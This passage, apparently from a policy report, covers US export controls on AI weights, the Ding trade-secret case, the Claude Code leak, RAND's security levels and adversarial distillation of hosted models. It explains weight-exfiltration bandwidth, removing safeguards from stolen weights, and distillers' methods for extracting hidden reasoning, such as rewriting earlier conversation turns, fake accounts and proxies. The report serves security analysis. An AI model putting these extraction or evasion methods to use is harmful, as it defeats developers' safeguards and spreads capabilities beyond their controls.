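The exclusion for published material already put open weights outside the rule, but BIS also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Using these models, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that the large developers hadn't, such as translation services for particular languages.

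This followed advice from another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In July 2024 the NTIA published a report on models with widely available weights, which Biden had asked for the year before. It recommended monitoring these models rather than restricting them. The government would collect evidence about their risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became large enough. The NTIA wanted officials to watch the gap in ability between open and closed models, among other things. According to DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models*, the report also warned that open weights could help countries of concern and "undercut the aims of U.S. chip controls".

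BIS's position was reasonable for the open models of January 2025, but it depended on that gap staying wide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that a licence requirement for publication would have been hard to defend under free-speech law in any case, though the encryption cases left that question less settled than the essay suggests.

### Using chips to protect weights

BIS also used its power over chips to control how companies stored weights abroad. Data-centre companies that wanted one of the two authorisations had to accept a long list of conditions, several of which had nothing to do with chips. The full list is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulations.

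Without permission from BIS, an authorised company could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the United States and the allied countries, or rent computing to a customer based outside them to train one. It could store such a model's weights in a middle-group country only at a site owned or operated by a company from the United States or an allied country. The site had to meet a security standard that the American government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and outside auditors had to check it every year. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data. The server rooms could have no windows, and the company had to vet anyone who could enter the building alone.

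The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If the whole model could get out within six months at the permitted speed, people could use that connection only through a narrow interface built for a purpose such as answering questions. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that much data over six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second, or roughly 32,000 tokens per second. A popular service sends out text much faster than this, so the speed limit would not have been enough without a well-designed interface.

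Companies that broke the conditions risked losing their authorisation and their supply of chips. This was a serious threat to a data-centre business that needed new chips every year. It would have been a weaker deterrent to a company that already had all the chips it wanted, and would not have deterred a thief who already had the weights.

The conditions ended with an exemption for "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. A company required to keep a model in a guarded, windowless room would still have been free to post it on Hugging Face.

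### Objections and replies

Many allies were in the middle group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries, and Poland, a NATO member, was not. A German company would have needed American permission to open a large data centre in Warsaw, even though Germany and Poland belong to a single market. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis, *Silent Saboteurs*, argued that the rule split that market, and that some of the caps made no commercial sense and could soon become obsolete as AI changed.

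BIS answered the general complaint in advance by pointing out that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy restricted chips, so a rule that covered only China was easy to avoid. It also noted that most small orders would need no licence and that the caps still left room to train models somewhat behind the frontier. These are good arguments for watching where chips go, but weaker ones for giving Poland and Singapore the same cap, since the two countries differ greatly in size and in the risk of chips being diverted.

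Nvidia and Oracle warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. This was plausible over ten years but unlikely in 2025, when Huawei could make only a fraction of the AI chips that China itself wanted. Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a licence. Each company's position suited its business, since Nvidia and Oracle sell chips and computing abroad and Anthropic competes with foreign laboratories.

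Companies also complained that the rule was too complicated. It filled 41 pages of the *Federal Register*, and a buyer had to work through several overlapping exceptions to find out whether it needed a licence. Much of the complexity came from BIS's attempts to spare ordinary customers. A worldwide licence requirement with no exceptions would have been simple to understand but much more burdensome.

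The objection about open weights became stronger within a week. On 20 January DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that Rhodium Group considered comparable to OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download R1, including the people the rule was meant to keep away from advanced models. R1's release would not have exempted any closed model from control, because training a model to match it took far less compute than the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

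The control on weights still had a purpose after R1. A closed model well ahead of everything published is worth stealing, and a licence requirement could have helped protect it until open models caught up, which would probably have taken months rather than years. Bureau of Industry and Security officials acknowledged that the companies with the best closed models already had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. The rule would probably have affected these companies mainly by determining which countries they could put their servers in and how well they had to guard those servers.

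### Rescission and what remained

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The new administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. BIS also promised a replacement, but did not say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

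The remote access rule formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. Until then, the Diffusion Rule had remained in the regulations for 18 months while officials had instructions to ignore it. The remote access rule replaces some of its chip controls, particularly in countries where BIS expects smuggling. BIS has not issued a general replacement for 4E091. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release is not an export control, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it apparently excludes open weights.

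Unpublished weights are still subject to the more general parts of American export law. A company needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a recipient it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military and intelligence purposes. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies that these catch-all controls could also apply to chips used to train AI models. BIS can also write to a single company and require it to get a licence for a particular item.

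## Stolen and leaked code, and the protection of weights

After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, American developers continued to decide for themselves how to guard their unpublished weights and code. The law mostly applies after a theft. In two recent cases, a Google engineer copied designs for the supercomputers that train Google's models, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, but neither gave anyone a working model.

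### Google's supercomputer designs

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then founded his own, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

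The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the files described: Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The listed trade secrets do not include any model's weights.

The files would have helped someone develop models only if they already had a lot of hardware. Chip designs are of little use without a factory that can make advanced chips. Software for coordinating Google's own chips would have needed heavy rewriting to work on Nvidia's or Huawei's. The material on graphics chips was probably the most useful to a Chinese company, since it could have bought or rented such chips.

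Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. They later expanded the case to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

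In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

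Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The network consisted of five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

There is no public evidence that anyone built a supercomputer from the files. The case is worrying mainly because an employee with ordinary access and a clumsy plan could copy confidential files for a year.

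### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a program that runs on a programmer's computer and lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public site for software packages, in a compressed form that is hard to read. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that the latest version included a source map by mistake. A source map is a debugging file, and this one let anyone turn the compressed program back into the original source code.

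Fortune (2026) confirmed the leak with Anthropic and put it at around 500,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic took the package down, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data had leaked. Days earlier, it had accidentally left nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model.

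VentureBeat describes the leaked program as a harness, the software around a model that turns its text into actions. Readers could see how Anthropic divides work between agents, which internal tools it uses and which features it was still developing. NDTV notes that the leak included no weights.

Nobody could run Claude with the leaked code, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code sends the programmer's request and the relevant files to those servers, then carries out the instructions that come back. A copy works the same way, so it is useless without an account or another model to connect to.

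The leak may have helped competitors who connected the code to another model. Goemans and colleagues argue that the software around a model adds to its abilities, and a developer could adapt Anthropic's techniques to an open-weight model. The advantage was probably small, because OpenAI and Google had already published the source code of their own command-line coding tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, without releasing the weights of the models behind them.

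### What training know-how is worth

Training methods are worth more to a rival than product code. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run, but they can apply it to every model they train from then on, provided they have the compute, data and engineers.

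One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This technique helped turn language models into useful assistants. A rival that learned the technique before it was published could have used it to improve each of its later models.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The report's main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Protecting methods from a capable government would take much more, including isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would also slow research.

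Such restrictions may not be worthwhile for a secret that will soon get out anyway. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that people often move between companies and take secrets with them. He also judged in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model. A method that gives a three-month lead is still valuable, but a company could lose that lead by disrupting its own research to protect the method.

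### Do better methods help small budgets?

How much a thief gains from a method also depends on how much compute the thief has. Epoch AI researchers had estimated that better methods made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They measured each improvement by how much compute it saves:

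**gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result**

They began by changing one component of a small model at a time, such as the training procedure or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. Because the gains overlapped, a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x, rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate results. Including estimates from other papers for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

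The researchers then compared whole designs at several sizes, testing the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models, against the LSTM, the earlier standard. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the compute budgets of notable 2023 models gave a gain of 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else together added 2.6. These factors multiply to roughly 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

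| | Small scale | 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Estimated total gain | 76 | 3,360 |
| Time on one H100 at half its peak | 2 seconds | 7,300 hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About a tenth of a cent | About $15,000 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods have helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones. The bottom rows of the table apply the first section's assumptions to their figures. The paper's small scale is far below anything a company would steal secrets for, and almost any company can now afford its 2023 scale. The result therefore gives little reason to think that a funded start-up or a government laboratory would fail to benefit from a stolen method. The large figure is also an extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

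The paper also found that a method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer needs a lot of compute to discover that it is worth using. A list of what worked and what didn't in a leading company's largest experiments could therefore save a rival a lot of money, even if every idea on the list had already been published.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with large amounts of compute, and finds measurable benefits from the first kind in small models. The second kind is of limited use to anyone short of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that even a sudden leap in the quality of methods would not bring unlimited progress until developers had enough compute to use them.

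In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much compute, improvements shared by all developers, and each developer's own methods affected scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers got the same score with up to 61 times less compute than others. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold over the period.

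The 61-fold difference is probably larger than the gain from any secret that someone could steal, because it covers everything that raises a score without more compute, including better data and training on the answers of a stronger model. Efficiency also varied between models from the same company, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so a company that knows how to make one efficient model evidently doesn't always manage it with the next.

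### The case that secrets can replace chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays Situational Awareness that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought companies needed to protect their methods years before they needed to protect their weights as strongly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that a country with stolen methods could make up for some of its hardware disadvantage, and they cite DeepSeek as an example of how much good methods can save.

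Two papers on compute controls support part of this view. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 improvements used in leading open models and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end of that range, a government relying on chip controls would have very little time before a dangerous ability took little compute to build.

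The delay formula from the discussion of DeepSeek gives a rough idea of what a thief would gain. Suppose a laboratory has one-fifth of the leader's compute, and its methods need three times as much compute for the same result. It is effectively at a 15-fold disadvantage. If training efficiency improves 3.7-fold a year, the laboratory is about 25 months behind. Stealing all of the leader's methods would remove the factor of three and shorten the gap by about ten months, to 15. The laboratory would then have to keep up with the leader's new methods or steal those too.

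Ten months is a valuable gain from a single theft, and a larger difference in methods would save more time. But Aschenbrenner's claim requires a secret worth more than a 10-fold increase in compute, and Mertens and colleagues found differences of that size mainly among smaller models. Secrets seem to substitute well for compute when the aim is to reproduce an existing ability, but much less well when the aim is to overtake the leader. This could change, because the data Mertens and colleagues used end before developers made some of their largest gains from reinforcement learning.

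### RAND's five security levels

Someone who wants to use a model rather than build one would do best to steal its weights. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that weights deserve special protection because developers put their data, methods and compute into producing them, and a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. RAND estimated that running a leading model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

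Weights are also easier to protect than code because they are very large and most employees who use a model never need to read or copy them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and set out five security levels (SLs). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop more capable attackers.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Examples of added defences |
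|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, records of who has access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
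| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the weights |

SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company would need SL3 to defend its weights against an employee like Ding. In 2024 RAND did not think standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the measures for SL5 still needed development.

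Developers usually describe their security in their own terms, which are hard to match to RAND's levels. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including a requirement for two people to approve access to weights. It said the controls were meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that targeted the company specifically or sophisticated insiders. This standard is close to SL3 but protects less against insiders. Anthropic was still applying it to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

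Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its February 2025 safety framework. It recommended that the whole field adopt SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google did not say in the framework which level its own systems met. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss secret projects and had begun blocking unapproved connections to the outside internet.

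A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that is right, they were well protected against ordinary criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders have trouble checking such estimates because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

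### Limiting outbound data

The size of a model's weights gives defenders an advantage. If a company limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a complete copy takes a long time to get out:

**time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second**

A model with 780 billion parameters takes up 1.56 TB at 16 bits per parameter, while the file that exposed Claude Code's source code was 59.8 MB.

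| Outbound limit | 1.56 TB of weights | 59.8 MB of code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | About 35 hours | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | About 144 days | 8 minutes |

At the higher limit, someone could steal the weights over a long weekend, while at the lower one the company would have months to notice an unusual flow of data and cut the connection. A limit does little good if no people or programs are monitoring the network, and it does very little to protect code.

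The company should base its limit on the smallest version of the model worth stealing. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 390 GB and would take 36 days to transfer instead of 144. The Diffusion Rule set a stricter threshold than either, since it required special precautions on any connection that could carry the whole model within six months.

It is hard to run a popular service under one low limit. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A million people would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed 1.56 TB takes little more than two hours. The company can instead set separate limits for groups of machines and restrict their outside connections to customers' requests and the model's answers. RAND recommends a restricted software interface at SL3 and specialised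 hardware for outside connections at SL4.

Limits on network speed also inconvenience a company's own engineers, who may need to move weights quickly between data centres. Each exception needs its own approval and monitoring. The limits do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is why RAND's levels also include guards and bans on personal devices. They also do not prevent distillation, which uses answers that the service was supposed to send out.

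### What a thief would still lack

Holding 1.56 TB of weights in memory takes 20 H100s, which together cost $40 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A criminal group or small company could afford that for private use. Serving the public on Google's scale would require hundreds of thousands of chips, as well as customers willing to buy access to a stolen model.

The thief would also have only one version of the model. The thief could fine-tune it for new tasks, and the weights might reveal some of the methods used to produce them, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, but the weights alone would not be enough to build a successor. If Brundage is right about how short companies' leads are, rivals would match the stolen model within months, and the original developer would soon replace it with a better one.

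This is a serious disadvantage for a thief who wants to compete in the market. It matters less to a government laboratory that already has engineers and chips, because the laboratory could use the stolen model to help develop its own. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need a large customer base or newer models. They could also try to remove the model's safeguards through further training, and the developer would have no way to switch off the copy.

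## Distillation: copying a model's abilities through its answers

A limit on outgoing data can keep a model's weights on a company's servers, but a company that sells access to the model still has to send out answers. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. This can spread the original model's abilities even if its weights never leak. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

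Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some sell distillation as a service. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for leading AI companies, distinguishes this authorised kind from "adversarial" distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The training works the same way in both, but adversarial distillation is done without the model developer's permission.

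### From answers to a second model

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The work has three steps:

1. Collect prompts that exercise the skill you want, from public datasets, another model or real customers.
2. Send them to the teacher, save its answers and throw out the bad ones.
3. Train the student, which is usually an existing model, to produce the saved answers when it gets the same prompts.

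CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the model and how often. Stanford used distillation to train Alpaca in 2023, with 52,000 examples.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on how much the teacher reveals. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the student's developer can see all of these, training tries to minimise this loss at each position in the text:

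**loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)**

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A developer who sees only the text has to use a simpler loss, where y is the token the teacher picked:

**loss = −ln q(y)**

Suppose the text so far is "Take this tablet with". The teacher gives "water" 60%, "food" 30% and "milk" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The first loss is 1.02, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training on the full probabilities corrects all three of the student's estimates at once. With text alone, the student gets only one word, and one time in ten that word is "milk", which raises a probability that is already too high. Over many samples the second loss averages out to the first, but long texts rarely repeat the same context, so the student usually gets one sample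 per context.

In the 2015 paper that gave distillation its name, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean measured how much more a model learns from another model's probabilities than from correct labels alone. They trained a speech recogniser on 3% of their data. With only the correct labels, it classified 44.5% of test sounds correctly. With probabilities from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% they got by training on all the data directly.

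Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can calculate the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Hosted services usually return only text, or text with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn from this reasoning trace how to reach the answer as well as what it is. Companies that sell hosted access therefore tend to hide the trace or show a summary.

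### Style and ability

Early distillation from ChatGPT copied its style much better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students barely improved on their base models in tests of factual knowledge and coding, except where the training examples closely matched the test. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding examples. Imitating style may also be why Alpaca did so well in its creators' blind comparison.

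Training on a model's reasoning traces can transfer ability as well as style. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning traces from its own model R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, compared with R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen base model with reinforcement learning and no teacher, it scored only 47.0%.

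Even a small number of traces can help a lot. Later that month a group led by Stanford researchers published s1, a Qwen model of the same size fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. It solved 15 of the AIME's 30 questions, up from 8 before the fine-tuning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so Qwen must already have had most of the knowledge, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length.

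Anthropic has tested how much the full traces help a distiller. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by Xu Chao (许超) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore increased the failures by about 44%, but still left the distiller with a capable coding model.

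Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this claim, but the claim fits the s1 result, in which the examples mainly improved how the student used knowledge it already had. If the claim is right, filtering dangerous topics out of a hosted model's answers won't be enough to prevent a student from gaining those abilities.

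### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a memo that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to the memo, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by The News, DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models, and accounts linked to them had used third-party routers to hide where requests came from.

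Anthropic's first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report named seven companies.

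| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
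| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The totals cover different periods, and Alibaba's overlaps with the June figure. The number of exchanges also doesn't equal the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

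Some companies didn't need accounts. Proxy services resell Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and some of them save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts like these and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service.

Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts, because the evidence is mostly network addresses and account records that Anthropic holds. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), support much of what Anthropic says in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies name six developers, five of them also on Anthropic's list, but may have relied partly on the companies' own evidence.

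DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to the earlier suspicion in September 2025, in documents published with their *Nature* paper on R1. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had read web pages containing AI-generated text. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the American advisory on 9 September 2026. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The argument that developers everywhere distil is a fair defence of distillation in general, but it does not justify the fake identities and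 stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes.

### Defences at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's newest defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Users see a summary of it, and new customers who connect their own software to Claude can't rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had used to make the model reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort requests, to find and block extraction attempts. It limits or bans suspicious accounts and demands proof of identity from some users. Since 24 September it has charged for many of the requests it blocks.

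Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The estimate can only cover campaigns that Anthropic has recognised. A 90 percent cut would still have left Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges, 15,000 times as many examples as the s1 group used.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. Hiding it does make such failures harder for honest customers to notice.

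It isn't clear that hiding the traces will work for long. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of such defences stop too early, because a real distiller would also train the student with reinforcement learning. After that extra training, some defences that had seemed effective no longer worked. Data easily available from current services improved the students' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. OpenAI found that exact traces kept their advantage over summaries, but its students had only light reinforcement learning, so the two results may be compatible.

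A company can also alter the traces it does show. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose a teacher's words so that its reasoning remains useful to readers but teaches a student less. In an example from a talk on the paper, the teacher still solved 80% of its problems, while the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The altered traces mostly looked sensible but contained oddities, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a distiller could filter some of these out.

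Distillers can also switch to another model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation at all.

### Testing and research that look the same

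Many legitimate customers send the same kinds of requests as distillers. A business choosing between chatbots may ask each one thousands of similar questions, and a university group may collect answers to study how a model reasons. In Anthropic's example of a distiller's prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request any consultancy might make.

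Request volume doesn't reliably distinguish distillers from ordinary users either. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On average, that is at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy coding agent can easily exceed. Anthropic instead looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. This should work well against large networks of fake accounts, but less well against a patient distiller with one respectable corporate account. Xu reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifier, which could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests.

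American developers distil from one another too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distilling from closed models a long-standing grey area. It says that xAI distilled from OpenAI and that the non-profit institute Ai2 used a mixture of open and closed models to build its Olmo models. A ban on training with another model's answers would therefore apply to much of the industry. A rule against fraudulent access would be narrower and easier to justify, but it would not stop a company from buying transcripts someone else had collected.

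### What the student's developer still needs

Training a model on another model's answers takes little compute. Suppose Alibaba had trained on all 151 million exchanges and they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess. That would be about 300 billion tokens, or 3% of the training data for the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section. Training that model on them would take about 100,000 H100-hours and cost $200,000. Buying the answers at $25 per million tokens would cost about $7.5 million.

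Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, repeats the argument. The calculation suggests this is only partly right, since a laboratory with 256 H100s could finish the distillation step in just over two weeks. Chip controls have more effect on the rest of the work, which includes training the base model, running large amounts of reinforcement learning and serving customers.

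A developer who can't afford to train a base model can download one, as the Alpaca and s1 groups did. Someone with very few chips could therefore train an open model on a closed model's answers and make it good at a particular skill. Its general knowledge would still come mostly from the base model, which someone else needed the hardware to train.

It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The American security agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. According to ASIS International, a White House memo in April claimed more narrowly that distilled models could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The best evidence would come from training the same base model with and without the American models' answers, but only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

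The published experiments support a position between those two claims. Distillation seems to transfer reasoning and coding skills well and factual knowledge badly. DeepSeek admitted that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, but one would expect that of a company short of compute, whether or not it distilled. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, and no collection of Claude's answers would have replaced most of them. Distillation probably saved these companies months of experiments on how to train a model to reason and use tools. It also keeps them dependent on others for those skills, because they can't copy a model before its developer lets anyone use it.

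### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

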